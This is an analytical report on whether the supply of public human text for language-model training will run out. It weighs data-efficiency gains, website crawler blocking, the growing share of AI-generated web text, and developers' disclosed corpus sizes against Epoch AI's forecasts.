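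Ensembles seem especially unlikely to help by the time the stock of text runs out. Baron and colleagues estimate that, for a dataset of U tokens, training two models is better than training one once the compute budget exceeds roughly 14,000 × U^1.9 FLOP. For 100 trillion tokens, that threshold is about 6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, over 100 times the compute of the run that exhausts the stock. The exact figure is unreliable because they fitted the rule on datasets of at most 400 million tokens, but it would have to be too high by two orders of magnitude for ensembles to be worthwhile at the exhaustion date.

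### Small models and weak baselines

A sceptic can therefore accept every measurement and still doubt that the forecast should change. *Pre-training under infinite compute* used at most 1.6 billion tokens, about 1/60,000 of the filtered stock. It also compared its technique with a method that had stopped improving as compute increased. Any technique that can use extra compute will compare well with one that can't, but at a ratio of 16 ordinary training is still improving.

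Poorly tuned baselines can inflate the gains further. In one test, the researchers continued training an existing model of 3 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Their ensemble scored 40.6%, against 39.2% for an ordinary run on the full 73 billion tokens, which they describe as using 17.5 times less data. But a single model went from 30.6% to 35.8% on the same 4 billion tokens when they repeated the text and reduced the batch size (the amount of text processed between adjustments to the model). Slightly more than half of the ensemble's improvement therefore came from better settings and more passes over the text, and the run on 73 billion tokens had neither.

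Both points have reasonable replies. Across datasets of 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, loss fell with more text at nearly the same rate for all three methods, which implies that the saving stays a constant multiple as datasets grow. This is encouraging, though it is an extrapolation from four dataset sizes. Better settings also help any developer that doesn't have them yet. In Fang and colleagues' ten-pass experiment, stronger weight decay already helped at a compute ratio of about 100. Predictions from small runs have also been accurate at moderately larger scales. Roberts and colleagues forecast the loss of their 22-billion-parameter model to within 1.1% from runs with at most 1/33 of its compute.

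### Compute efficiency is not data efficiency

Some readers of the forecasts expect general progress in training methods to solve the problem. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that such progress cuts the compute needed for a given level of performance by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year (95% interval 0.1 to 0.8), or a factor of about 2.5. Demand for text grows by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, so the two rates appear to cancel.

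Using compute more efficiently can require more text. Chinchilla beat Gopher with the same compute by training on more than four times as much text, which made the shortage of text worse. Sparse models also get more from each operation but need more tokens. Ensembles, by contrast, save text by using more compute.

Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so a 2.5-fold saving in compute can come from using fewer active parameters, less text, or both. If it comes entirely from parameters, it does not extend the supply of text. If it comes entirely from text, data efficiency improves by the full 0.4 orders of magnitude. An even split reduces each by a factor of 1.6, or 0.2 orders of magnitude. Savings in text would have to make up 95% of Ho and colleagues' central rate to cancel the growth in demand.

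Nobody seems to have measured the actual share. Villalobos and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they did not know it, but they thought data efficiency might be improving fast enough to make up for running out of text. Experiments since then compare methods at a given moment and don't estimate a yearly rate of improvement.

### What would cancel the deadline

A single improvement in data efficiency only postpones the date when text runs out. By the earlier conversion, a method that lets a model learn five times as much from each token would delay it by about 1.8 years. The 2.1-fold gain from strong weight decay would delay it by ten months and the 3.75-fold gain from ensembles by a year and a half, if either gain held at full scale. Postponing the date indefinitely would require data efficiency to increase about 2.4-fold every year. After ten years at that rate, a model would have to learn as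 much from one token as it now learns from 6,300.

Slower, steady progress still helps a great deal, because demand then gains on the stock more slowly. The table repeats the earlier calculation, in which demand has to grow 40-fold from the start of 2024, but subtracts a yearly gain in data efficiency.

| Yearly gain in data efficiency | In orders of magnitude | Exhaustion date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Early 2028 |
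| 1.26 times | 0.1 | Autumn 2029 |
| 1.6 times | 0.2 | End of 2032 |
| 2 times | 0.3 | 2044 |
| 2.4 times | 0.38 | Never |

An even split of Ho and colleagues' rate would delay the forecast date by almost five years, more than any other adjustment considered so far. The requirement also falls if compute grows more slowly. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, demand for text would grow only 1.6-fold under the square-root rule, and the even split would be enough to match it.

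The published experiments allow a crude estimate of the pace of improvement. The baseline method in *Pre-training under infinite compute* follows the advice that Muennighoff and colleagues gave in May 2023, and the paper's ensembles, published in September 2025, needed 3.75 times less text. That is a gain of 0.25 orders of magnitude a year, about two thirds of the rate required. Two papers are too few to establish a trend, and this gain took thousands of times the compute of a single compute-optimal pass, so the rate a frontier developer could have achieved over those 28 months was probably much lower.

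## Audits of websites that block AI crawlers

Developers can get more out of text they have already collected by repeating it and using better training methods. Website owners can limit how much text developers collect, and many have tried to since 2023.

Most of these sites use robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers (programs that copy web pages in bulk) may fetch. Each rule names a crawler, such as OpenAI's GPTBot or Common Crawl's CCBot, and lists the parts of the site it should not fetch. Compliance is voluntary, so a crawler can ignore the file and download every page. A site's terms of service are a contract in ordinary language, so they can also forbid particular uses of its content, such as building a competing product. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) notes that most crawlers ignore these terms, although a site may be able to enforce them in court.

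Only logins, paywalls and network-level blocking can keep out a crawler that ignores robots.txt, because the server refuses to send the page. Sites usually leave network-level blocking to a company such as Cloudflare, whose servers sit between the site and its visitors. These servers check each request for signs of a crawler, such as its declared name or network address, and can return an error, a puzzle meant for humans or a decoy page. Liu, Luo and colleagues found in *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) that network-level blocking is stronger than robots.txt but incomplete. For example, it can't stop Google from training on a site without also removing the site from Google Search, because the same crawler gathers pages for both. Google lets sites refuse only training by listing a special name in robots.txt, but this works only if Google obeys the file.

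### The 2024 baseline

Longpre and colleagues of the Data Provenance Initiative audited about 14,000 web domains that supply text to C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three open training datasets built from Common Crawl. About 3,950 of the domains were in the top 2,000 by tokens for at least one dataset. The other 10,000 were a random sample of the 10.1 million domains that all three datasets share. To measure change, the team retrieved monthly copies of each site's robots.txt and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024, using the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine.

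The team counted a token as restricted if its site's robots.txt barred at least one of the main AI or archive crawlers from the entire site. The restricted share of all tokens rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% in April 2024. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% within a year. News sites had the largest increase, from 3% to nearly 45%.

These shares overstate the loss to any single developer, because a site that blocks only OpenAI still counts as restricted. In the largest C4 sources, sites that blocked OpenAI supplied 25.9% of tokens, compared with 13.3% for sites that blocked Anthropic, 9.8% for Google's AI crawler and 4.1% for Meta. The exhaustion date should therefore differ somewhat between companies.

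Terms of service restricted between 45% and 55% of all tokens, far more than robots.txt did. These estimates have a margin of error of plus or minus 15 percentage points for C4 and 30 for RefinedWeb. Most of these terms forbid crawling in general, since clauses about AI became common only in 2024. Part of the gap between the two measures arises because site owners must list every unwanted crawler by name in robots.txt, and some get the names wrong. On 4.5% of websites, the file blocked "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", names that Anthropic does not recognise, but not its actual crawler, ClaudeBot.

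### Where restrictions stand in 2026

Later audits mostly count websites instead of tokens, so they don't extend the 2024 series directly. The closest comparison is *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025), which filtered FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, to remove every page that robots.txt closed to major AI crawlers in January 2025. The filter removed 8% of the tokens. This figure fits Longpre and colleagues' forecast of a further rise of 2 to 4 percentage points by April 2025, although the dataset is different.

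Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked the million most visited websites in September 2025 and found that 10.6% of them, and 25.2% of the top thousand, blocked GPTBot. They also found that over 20% of the FineWeb-Edu tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that now block Common Crawl from the same pages. That is much higher than Fan's 8%, probably because Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled only popular domains, which block crawlers more often.

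Few ordinary websites opt out of AI training. For *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) crawled 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites in October 2026. The share that opted out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic, and sites on a list of popular sites opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest. The crawled sites came from Common Crawl's records, which tend to leave out sites that block its crawler. In a random sample from the complete Slovak registry, 4.30% opted out, compared with 2.94% of the Slovak sites from Common Crawl, so audits based on Common Crawl can miss about a third of the sites that opt out.

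Many website owners refuse AI training only because their platform does so by default. Shoptet, a platform for online shops, added a line refusing AI training to its customers' robots.txt files in August or September 2026. Without that line, the Czech refusal rate would drop from 3.82% to 0.84%. Default settings like this covered 60% to 95% of a platform's sites, while settings that owners had to switch on reached at most 2.1%. The amount of text open to crawlers could therefore change quickly if a few large providers changed their defaults.

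Cloudflare is the largest such provider. On 1 July 2025 it announced that it would block AI crawlers by default. Since then, according to Lawenda, it has asked the owners of new domains whether to block them. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) reports that between July 2025 and January 2026, nearly seven times as many websites actively blocked AI crawlers as blocked search crawlers. A stricter default took effect on 15 September 2026. According to The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls* (2026), Cloudflare now blocks training crawlers on pages with advertisements unless the owner decides otherwise. Crawlers that gather pages for both search and training fall under whichever rule is stricter.

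*Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up* puts Cloudflare's share of the internet at nearly 20%. In the 2024 audit, domains with advertisements supplied 24% of C4's tokens and 45% of RefinedWeb's. If Cloudflare's customers are typical and all keep the new default, it blocks the sources of roughly 5% of C4's tokens and 9% of RefinedWeb's, about as much as robots.txt restricted in total in 2024. Unlike robots.txt, the block doesn't depend on the crawler's cooperation.

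### Whether crawlers obey

The main training crawlers seem to respect robots.txt. When Liu and colleagues tested crawlers on their own websites, GPTBot, ClaudeBot, CCBot and Meta's training crawler all obeyed it, but ByteDance's Bytespider did not. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) found that compliance fell as the rules became stricter. Fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers re-read the file within a week, so some may have been following outdated rules. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) notes that some apparent violations by well-known crawlers come from other programs using their names.

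A program that obeys robots.txt may also stop doing so. Liu and colleagues found that ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI uses to open pages while answering a question, respected the file. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) saw no request for it from ChatGPT-User or xAI's equivalent in tests between September and November 2026, though Anthropic's fetcher did read it. These programs fetch pages for individual users and don't collect training data, so the result is only weak evidence about GPTBot. However, xAI's fetcher identified itself as an ordinary browser and sent requests from over a thousand networks, and a training crawler that did the same would be hard to block.

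Cloudflare reported that the share of its customers' sites that GPTBot reached fell from 35.46% to 28.97% in a year, as more customers blocked it at the network level. Bytespider's share fell from over 40% to 9.37%, though ByteDance may also have chosen to crawl less. Sites that post no refusal may also have network-level blocks. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) reports that 7% to 15% of 10,000 tested websites turned away automated browsers, depending on the browser's configuration. Whether a site did so depended more on its infrastructure provider than on its popularity.

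### Old copies and new pages

A block affects only what a crawler has yet to fetch, so it mainly reduces the flow of new and updated pages added each year rather than the stock of text already collected. Common Crawl has stored pages since 2008 and, as Fan and colleagues point out, applies a site's robots.txt only when it crawls. Copies made before the site changed its rules stay in the archive and in the datasets built from it.

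The stock would shrink if archives deleted old copies of pages or if developers excluded copies from sites that have since blocked AI crawlers. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open language model whose developers removed such copies. Even then, some of the text remains available because other sites have republished it. After Fan and colleagues removed the blocked sites from FineWeb-Edu, documents sharing a long passage with nytimes.com were still three quarters as common as before.

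Existing archives preserve only part of the text counted in the forecasts, however. Common Crawl holds about a quarter of the tokens on the indexed web, by Epoch AI's estimates. If no developer has a copy of the rest, blocking crawlers there cuts off old pages as well as new ones. Developers run their own crawlers and may hold much more than Common Crawl does, but outsiders can't tell how much.

### The effect on the exhaustion date

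Epoch AI did not subtract blocked pages from the stock of text in either of its papers. The table shows the result of subtracting them, using the 2024 paper's growth in demand. The calculation assumes that blocked pages are lost permanently and ignores copies collected before they were blocked.

| Text that developers lose | Share of the stock | Exhaustion comes earlier by |
|---|---|---|
| Everything robots.txt restricted in 2024 | 7% | 1 month |
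| The share restricted at the largest sources, applied to the whole web | 33% | 5.5 months |
| Half the web | 50% | 9.5 months |
| Everything that terms of service restricted | 55% | 11 months |

Archived copies make these shifts smaller. If the archived quarter of the indexed web stays usable and developers lose half of the rest, text runs out about six and a half months sooner instead of nine and a half. If developers had collected every existing page by the start of 2024 and then lost access to all new ones, text would run out about three months sooner than with a stock growing 5% a year.

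Longpre and colleagues warned that restrictions would "severely hamper" the growth of training datasets. For robots.txt, that looks exaggerated when measured in tokens, because demand grows so fast that a 7% loss matters little. The warning would be more accurate if courts enforced terms of service, but even then the median exhaustion date would move only from early 2028 to early 2027.

### Why the lost text may matter more than its share

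The sites most likely to block AI crawlers are also some of the best maintained. In the 2024 audit, 26.5% of the 2,000 domains with the most tokens restricted AI crawlers, compared with 3.4% of the random sample. Half of the large domains were news sites or periodicals, and a quarter had some form of paywall. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55.4% of news outlets with a high rating for factual reporting blocked GPTBot, but only 3.7% of those with a low rating did. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that just under 60% of the top 500 news sites blocked AI crawlers, compared with fewer than 10% of top retailers.

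The quality of the blocked pages affects the forecast because Epoch AI counts only about 20% of raw text as usable. If blocked pages are of average quality, losing 7% of the raw stock removes 7% of the usable stock and makes the exhaustion date one month earlier. If they all belong to the best fifth, the loss is 35% of the usable stock and the date is six months earlier. The true figure is probably in between. Blocked sites also publish much of the text about recent events, which repeated training on older pages cannot replace.

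The experiments so far give less cause for concern. Fan and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with and without the blocked sites. The average score on general knowledge tests was 42.5% with the sites and 42.8% without them. When a further 1,158 news publishers were removed, it was 42.6%. Fan and colleagues did find losses in biomedical knowledge, in facts from tables and lists, and in resistance to deliberately misleading claims. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found no decline in the educational quality of FineWeb, the larger dataset from which FineWeb-Edu was selected. The share of text that passed the quality threshold rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since.

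Neither result covers a shortage of text, though. Fan's models trained on a small part of the available dataset, so other pages could easily replace blocked ones. A developer near the exhaustion date would have no spare pages and would have to repeat text or accept worse text. The experiments therefore show that current restrictions do little harm to the mix of text, but not how much harm they would do once developers need every good page.

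### Permissions and possession

An audit of crawler permissions records what site owners ask for, which can differ widely from the text developers have. Developers can license some of the blocked text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, Le Monde and several other newspapers allow OpenAI's crawlers but block others, and attribute such exceptions to licensing agreements. OpenAI told Nature that its sources included partnerships for non-public data, which counts of web pages would not include.

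Text can also reach a developer indirectly. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave each crawler that visited their test websites a different version, then asked 18 chatbots about the sites. Many chatbots repeated details that only search engines' crawlers had received, and robots.txt rules had little effect once a search engine had indexed a page. The details appeared in live answers, not training data, but a developer could train on text obtained the same way. If a company trains on its users' conversations, its training data may also include pages that its assistant opened for them, even from sites that block its training crawler.

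## Measurements of new human writing and AI-generated text on the web

Even if every website stayed open to crawlers, the supply of human text would depend on how much people keep writing and whether developers can distinguish it from language model output. In Epoch AI's 2024 forecast, the indexed web grows by 0% to 10% a year, which would add at most 51 trillion tokens in the first year. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that people uploaded 180 trillion to 500 trillion tokens in 2024. Their estimate is much higher because it includes closed platforms and doesn't subtract pages that disappear.

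### Conflicting signs of growth

Villalobos and colleagues had no direct measurement of the web's growth, so they looked at quantities that should be related to it. Global internet traffic grew by 24% in 2016, which they took as an upper limit because most traffic comes from people viewing content, not writing it. Internet users were increasing by only 2% to 4% a year, and Wikipedia pages by 2.6%. Tweets per Twitter user had stayed about the same, so there was little sign that each person was writing more.

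Growth in users doesn't reliably predict growth in text over a few years, because even a fixed number of people who write the same amount every year add to the total. Epoch AI estimates that the text uploaded in 2024 was 6% to 16% of all the text on the internet. If the amount people write each year doesn't increase, that percentage falls as the total grows, so the total can't keep growing at double-digit rates.

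The steady size of Google's index suggests slower growth, but people could still be adding around 10% a year if old pages disappear as fast as new ones appear. The average page in Common Crawl was also getting 2% to 4% longer each year, so the number of tokens would grow somewhat even if the number of pages stayed level. Developers who have already copied a page still have it after it disappears from the web, so the text they hold can grow faster than the live web.

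Common Crawl adds 3 billion to 5 billion pages a month, or 36 billion to 60 billion a year, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). Many of these must be repeat visits, since the whole archive had only 75 billion distinct addresses in 2024, so the page counts don't show how much of the text is new.

### How much of the web language models have written

Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, some of the web's new text has come from language models. Researchers estimate how much using AI detectors, programs that look for wording patterns more common in model output than in human writing. Detectors flag some human text as AI-generated (false positives) and miss some text that a model wrote.

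In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. They estimate that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text written or edited by a model. The share was 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages with no English.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, reported a much lower share for English pages, 10% in July 2026. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release, the share was over a third. Pew Research Center, which published the study, says only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, so the second figure comes from a small sample, at most about 1,500 pages for July.

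Other researchers sampled only new material. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled pages from the Internet Archive soon after they first appeared there. By mid-2025, about 35% were AI-generated or AI-assisted. The marketing firm Graphite studied articles and listicles in 2025, as described in TechRadar's *The internet is now mostly written by machines, study finds*, and updated its results to March 2026 in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*. Both times, it estimated that about half of new articles were AI-generated.

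*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classified whole websites by whether language models had written most of their informational text. The share of mostly model-written sites rose from 2.0% in late 2022 to 20.9% in the first seven months of 2026.

| Study | Sample | Detector | Human text wrongly flagged | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages, all languages | Open Pangram, plus Binoculars for pages with English | Open Pangram: 4.5% of English-only pages, 28.5% of bilingual pages (the estimate corrects for this) | 24% of all pages |
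| Bestvater and colleagues | 490,000 English pages | Open Pangram | About 1% | 10% of all pages, 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages new to the Internet Archive, 2022 to 2025 | Pangram v3 | None in small tests | 35% of new pages |
| Graphite, 2025 | 65,000 English articles | Surfer | 4.2% | About half of new articles |
| Graphite, 2026 | 55,400 English articles | Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero | 1.4% to 1.8% | 50% of new articles |
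| He and Govindan | 117,000 English websites | Binoculars, on 15 pages per site | 0.12% of sites | 20.9% of sites |

### Why the shares differ

Much of the difference arises because a snapshot of the web includes many pages that people wrote before ChatGPT existed. This is why the Pew study found 10% among all pages but 35% among recent ones. Graphite found an even higher share, perhaps because it counted only articles and listicles, which companies publish to attract search traffic.

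Both studies sampled Common Crawl in summer 2026 and used the same detector, Open Pangram, so old pages can't explain the gap between Pew's 10% and Visokay and colleagues' 32.8% for English pages. A more likely reason is that Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removed 42% of the pages in their snapshots. Pew describes no such cut-off. If those short pages are all human-written, counting them would lower 32.8% to 19%. Visokay and colleagues also adjusted for AI text that the detector misses. In their tests it caught about 72.5% of fully AI-generated English text, and without that adjustment the 19% would be about 14%. Different thresholds for flagging a page and different ways of extracting its text could explain the rest of the gap.

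Visokay and colleagues' 95% interval, 22.9% to 24.4%, looks too narrow. Nobody knows which web pages are AI-generated, so they had to use benchmark texts to estimate how often the detector misses AI-generated text. Their second detector, Binoculars, performed hardly better than chance on web pages, so the estimate depends heavily on Open Pangram. Pangram, the company that made it, also made detectors that Dolezal and colleagues and Graphite used, so the agreement among these studies is less independent than it looks.

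He and Govindan got better results from Binoculars by combining 15 longer pages from each site. In their tests, judging a site by one page missed up to about 15% of AI-dominated sites, and using 15 pages cut this to 1.5%. They still treat 20.9% as a lower bound, because open detectors often miss text from the newest models.

The trends also differ. In Graphite's data, the AI share of new articles has been flat since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found that the AI share of all pages has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 before. The share of all pages can keep rising as old pages drop out, even when the share of new articles is flat, but that alone would not explain the faster rise. Other kinds of pages, such as those of small businesses, may be catching up with articles in their share of AI text.

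### Whether people are writing less

None of these studies shows that people are writing less. If people published 100 articles a month before ChatGPT and still do, another 100 AI-generated articles a month would bring the AI share to half. The share would also be half if people now published only 50 articles a month and another 50 were AI-generated, but only in that case would the supply of new human text have fallen.

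Question-and-answer sites are the most obvious place to expect a decline in new human writing, because people can now ask a chatbot instead. On Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, fewer questions would also mean fewer human answers. Questions could also decline because the site's archive already answers more of them, or because users move to private chat groups.

Losing one forum would remove only a small share of new tokens. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that all of Reddit produces 75 billion tokens a year, although the daily numbers of posts and comments they cite imply only about 5 billion. Even the higher figure is 0.3% of what the indexed web would gain in a year at 5% growth.

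Villalobos and colleagues calculate that paying 10 million people to type 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Those words would amount to about 88 trillion tokens. If all of them were good enough to train on, they would nearly double the filtered stock of about 100 trillion distinct tokens and delay exhaustion by about nine months.

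### Separating human text from model output

AI-generated pages may slow the growth of the stock of human text by replacing pages that people would otherwise have written. They also make human pages harder to identify, so a developer that wants only human text has to run a detector over new crawls and accept its mistakes.

Visokay and colleagues' error rates allow a rough estimate of what filtering with Open Pangram would remove. Of 1,000 English-only pages, about 328 contain AI text. The detector would remove 238 of these and 30 of the 672 human pages, lowering the AI share from 33% to 12%. On 1,000 bilingual pages, it would remove more human pages (227) than AI pages (146). The false positives cluster within particular sites, so Visokay and colleagues suspect that page templates trigger them. If so, better text extraction might prevent many of these errors.

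A commercial detector, Pangram 4, flagged 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022 as AI-generated, so filtering with it would discard almost no human text. The obstacle to using it is price, since the company charges by the word. He and Govindan estimate that a proprietary detector would have cost them over 300 times as much as the open one they used.

Open Pangram has about 3 billion parameters, so running it once over all 510 trillion tokens of the indexed web would take about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The training run that Epoch AI expects to exhaust the stock of public human text would take more than 10,000 times as much.

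Developers can avoid some AI-generated text by choosing pages by date or source. Pages crawled before 2022 contain almost no model output, even if a detector flags them. AI text is also less common on central sites, meaning those that many important sites link to. In August 2026, 11.6% of pages on the most central sites contained it, compared with 27.5% on the least central. The share was about 6% on .edu and .gov sites and 29.5% on .com sites.

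Ordinary quality filters may not remove AI-generated pages, because models write tidy explanatory prose. Such pages could partly explain the rise in educational quality that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found, but that is a guess, since they did not separate AI-generated text from human writing.

### Training on a mixture

A developer could also leave the AI-generated pages in the training data. The main worry is model collapse, in which each generation of models trains on the output of earlier ones and produces less varied and less realistic text. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which repeated training on model output brought diminishing or even negative returns. In others, more varied data or a mixture of human and generated text reduced the damage.

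Dolezal and colleagues found some sign of lower variety on the web. AI-generated and AI-assisted pages were 33% more similar to one another than other pages were, by a standard measure of similarity in meaning. The researchers found no significant evidence that factual accuracy had fallen as AI text spread. They consider it an open question whether model collapse happens when the text comes from many different models, as it does on the web, or only when a model trains on text from its own predecessors.

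The web still resembles the mixtures of human and AI text more than the experiments that cause model collapse. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about three quarters of crawled pages contain no AI text, and developers can add older copies of the web. If the share of pages with AI text keeps rising by 8.1 percentage points a year, it will reach half by late 2029, after Epoch AI's median exhaustion date. AI-generated pages that enter training data by accident also differ from the text that some developers deliberately rewrite to extend their data, because nobody chose the source text or checked the result.

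### Why the date hardly moves

Even growth well above Epoch AI's range would have little effect on the forecast. If the stock grew by 20% a year instead of 10%, after ten years it would be about 2.4 times as large as it would have been at 10%. Demand grows by about that factor in one year.

The effect on the 2028 date is even smaller, because the faster growth has less time to build up. The table uses the earlier calculation, in which demand starts in 2024 at one fortieth of the effective stock.

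| Annual growth of the stock | Exhaustion date |
|---|---|
| −5% | End of 2027 |
| 0% | Spring 2028 |
| 5% | Mid-2028 |
| 10% | Autumn 2028 |
| 20% | Spring 2029 |

If the stock of human text would otherwise grow by 5% a year and AI text replaced half of the new human text, exhaustion would come about six weeks sooner. In early 2024, 7.0% of .com pages contained AI text, and losing 7% of the stock would bring exhaustion forward by a month. Losing 24%, the share of pages with AI text in August 2026, would bring it forward by less than four months. The actual loss would be smaller because developers still have older copies of the web.

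### Text about recent events

Token counts understate the value of new human writing about events, laws or software that earlier text couldn't cover. An AI-generated article about last month's election usually takes its facts from a human report, so ten such articles may add thousands of tokens but no new information.

The newspapers that supply many of those reports seem to contain less AI text than new web pages in general. Russell and colleagues examined 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in summer 2025 and detected AI use in about 9%, mostly at small local outlets.

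Programming forums also have value that their size doesn't reflect. If programmers stop discussing a new software library in public, model developers lose very few tokens, but some of what users have learned about the library's faults may not appear anywhere else.

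## The forecasts against the training corpora that developers have disclosed

Some developers publish how many tokens their models trained on, so readers can check the forecasts against real datasets. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the largest datasets contained 10 trillion tokens and projected that they would keep growing at their past rate of 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of 2.4. The table continues that trend from June 2024, when their paper appeared. The range reflects their 95% interval for the growth rate.

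| Middle of the year | Central trend, trillion tokens | Range, trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 24 | 19 to 30 |
| 2026 | 58 | 35 to 91 |
| 2027 | 138 | 65 to 275 |
| 2028 | 330 | 120 to 830 |

The earlier hand calculation counted from the start of 2024, which would put the trend at 89 trillion tokens by mid-2026. Counting from June is more lenient but still gives an exhaustion date in 2028.

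### Disclosed token counts

The largest disclosed datasets in spring 2024 were those of DBRX and Llama 3, and within about a year the largest disclosed token counts had more than doubled. Meta gave 40 trillion tokens for Llama 4 Scout, and Nesov's spring 2025 essay mentions a dataset of that size. Alibaba gave 36 trillion for Qwen3. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's own report, gives 33 trillion for the larger model, V4-Pro, and 32 trillion for V4-Flash.

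Many other developers of open models have used less text. The Chinese company Moonshot reports 15.5 trillion tokens in *Kimi K2* (2025). For models built with Korean in mind, *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) gives 19.7 trillion and *Motif 3* (2026) gives 12.5 trillion. The training stages in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), another of this group, add up to about 8.2 trillion. *K2-Horizon* (November 2026) describes four models that share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens.

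| Model | Date | Tokens | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBRX | Spring 2024 | 12 trillion | Text and code |
| Llama 3 | Spring 2024 | 15 trillion | Text and code |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 14.8 trillion | Text, code and mathematics |
| Llama 4 Scout | Spring 2025 | 40 trillion | Text and images |
| Qwen3 | Spring 2025 | 36 trillion | Text, code and some model-generated text |
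| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 trillion | Some model-generated text |
| Solar Open | January 2026 | 19.7 trillion | 4.5 trillion tokens of model-generated text |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Mid-2026 | 33 trillion | Web pages, code, mathematics and long documents |
| Motif 3 | August 2026 | 12.5 trillion | About 70% from Nvidia's public datasets |
| A.X K2 | August 2026 | 8.2 trillion | Some text in the form of instructions and answers |
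| K2-Horizon | November 2026 | 22 trillion | Model-generated text, possibly about 10 trillion tokens |

The models in the table are mostly open, and none comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The table therefore gives a minimum for the size of the world's largest training dataset, and one new disclosure could raise it.

### How much of each total is new human text

The forecasts concern distinct tokens of human text, whereas developers usually report one total for the whole corpus. These two counts differ most when developers add model-generated text. Removing the 4.5 trillion model-generated tokens from Solar Open's corpus leaves 15.2 trillion. If K2-Horizon's 22 trillion tokens include all of its roughly 10 trillion model-generated ones, about 12 trillion remain. Neither corpus would then contain noticeably more human text than Llama 3's did in 2024, although both are larger overall.

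Repeated text can also inflate a corpus's token count. DeepSeek's corpus has more than 32 trillion tokens and V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion, so the run made about one pass over the corpus. But developers often include their favourite sources several times in a corpus, as DeepMind did with Wikipedia for Chinchilla, so the number of distinct tokens could be well below 32 trillion.

Images also make the comparison harder. Moonshot's researchers found that mixing a small share of images into pretraining from early on worked better than adding many at the end (*Kimi K2.5 Technical Report*, 2026). If other developers do the same, more totals will combine text with images, and readers will be able to subtract the images only if developers report them separately.

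Villalobos and colleagues observed that common tokenizers produce similar counts for the same text. Motif 3's tokenizer is an exception because it can merge several words into a single token, so the model's 12.5 trillion training tokens represent more text than the same number would for most other models. DeepSeek's counts are easier to compare over time because V4 uses V3's tokenizer with a few special tokens added.

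Planned totals can also differ from the amount of text a model is trained on. The first stage of A.X K2's training was scheduled to use about 8 trillion tokens but used 6.4 trillion. Counting the full schedule would overstate the model's corpus by about 20%.

Outsiders can rarely answer these questions. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe that the formal definition of open-source AI requires. K2-Horizon is more useful because its developers have released the training data, logs and code, which would let other researchers count the distinct human tokens.

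### The 2022 forecast

In 2022, Epoch AI projected that the largest training datasets would reach the stock of high-quality text, about 12 trillion tokens, in 2024. The median date was early 2024 in one projection and mid-2024 in the other. DBRX reached this level in spring 2024 and Llama 3 passed it a few weeks later, almost exactly between the two medians forecast a year and a half earlier.

The forecast's date was more accurate than its inputs. At the published doubling time of 15.8 months, the largest dataset would have grown from 2 trillion words in October 2022 to 4.4 trillion by April 2024, or about 6 trillion tokens. Llama 3's dataset was two and a half times that size. The simulations had produced earlier dates than the published growth rate implies, which brought the forecast closer to what happened. The projection based on compute was more accurate about demand, with a median of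 about 16 trillion tokens in 2025.

The mistake was to underestimate the supply of usable text. Datasets kept growing after spring 2024, which they could not have done if 12 trillion tokens had been all the text worth using. Llama 4 Scout's dataset was more than three times that size, and DeepSeek-V4's was almost three times. Some of the increase came from images or generated text, but DeepSeek also describes collecting more human text. It built a larger multilingual corpus and gave priority to scientific papers, technical reports and other long documents.

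The 2022 definition of high-quality text included scientific papers, so DeepSeek's work may have added text to a category that was supposedly exhausted. The disclosed counts show that a shortage of curated text did not stop datasets from growing, but not whether developers have now used all the books and papers they can obtain.

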